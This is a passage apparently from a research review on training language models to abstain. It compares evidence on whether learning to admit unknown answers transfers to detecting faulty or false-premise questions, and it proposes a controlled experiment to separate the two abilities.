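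The smaller model became much better at recognizing its own limits, but its scores on faulty questions hardly changed. If both depended on one ability, they should have risen together. However, the training set had nearly three times as many extremely difficult problems as faulty ones, which favored recognizing limits. On the knowledge tasks, the model's DU-F1 was also close to the 67% it would get by calling every question faulty, so that score may not have measured much of its ability to detect faulty questions.

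Training on answerable problems alone also affected the two scores differently. On the reasoning tasks, DU-F1 fell by 47 points and MU-F1 by only 10. On the knowledge tasks, DU-F1 rose slightly while MU-F1 fell almost to zero. These opposite changes, like those in the smaller Tülu 3 model on AbstentionBench, are hard to attribute to a single ability. Here, though, a change in how the model used the two labels could also have produced them.

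### Which direction has more support

Training on answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know has the better record of improving abstention on unanswerable questions. The best result came from Cheng and colleagues' preference training, after which the model declined more questions about invented entities and answered more trivia questions correctly. The evidence is much weaker for false premises about familiar things. Qwen3-8B improved only slightly, and Llama 3 8B improved more but did worse on ordinary questions.

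The rough estimate from Abstain-R1 is nearly all the evidence for transfer in the other direction. The rewards probably explain part of this difference. R-Tuning, the Idk dataset and GeoDe train a model to respond "I don't know", which is also an acceptable way to decline an unanswerable question. Shi and colleagues gave no credit for that response on a sound problem, and Liang and colleagues penalized it. A model trained with those rewards could have become better at detecting gaps in its knowledge and still have learned not to report them.

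Ren and colleagues' problems would allow a fairer comparison. A researcher could train one copy of a model on ordinary and faulty problems and another on ordinary and extremely difficult ones, with the same reward for declining and no penalty for honestly admitting ignorance. The researcher could then test both copies on factual questions whose answers they know, factual questions whose answers they don't know, and false-premise questions paired with sound versions. If each copy's *d*′ rose only for the kind of question it had trained on, the two abilities would be separate in practice, and a developer would have to train both.
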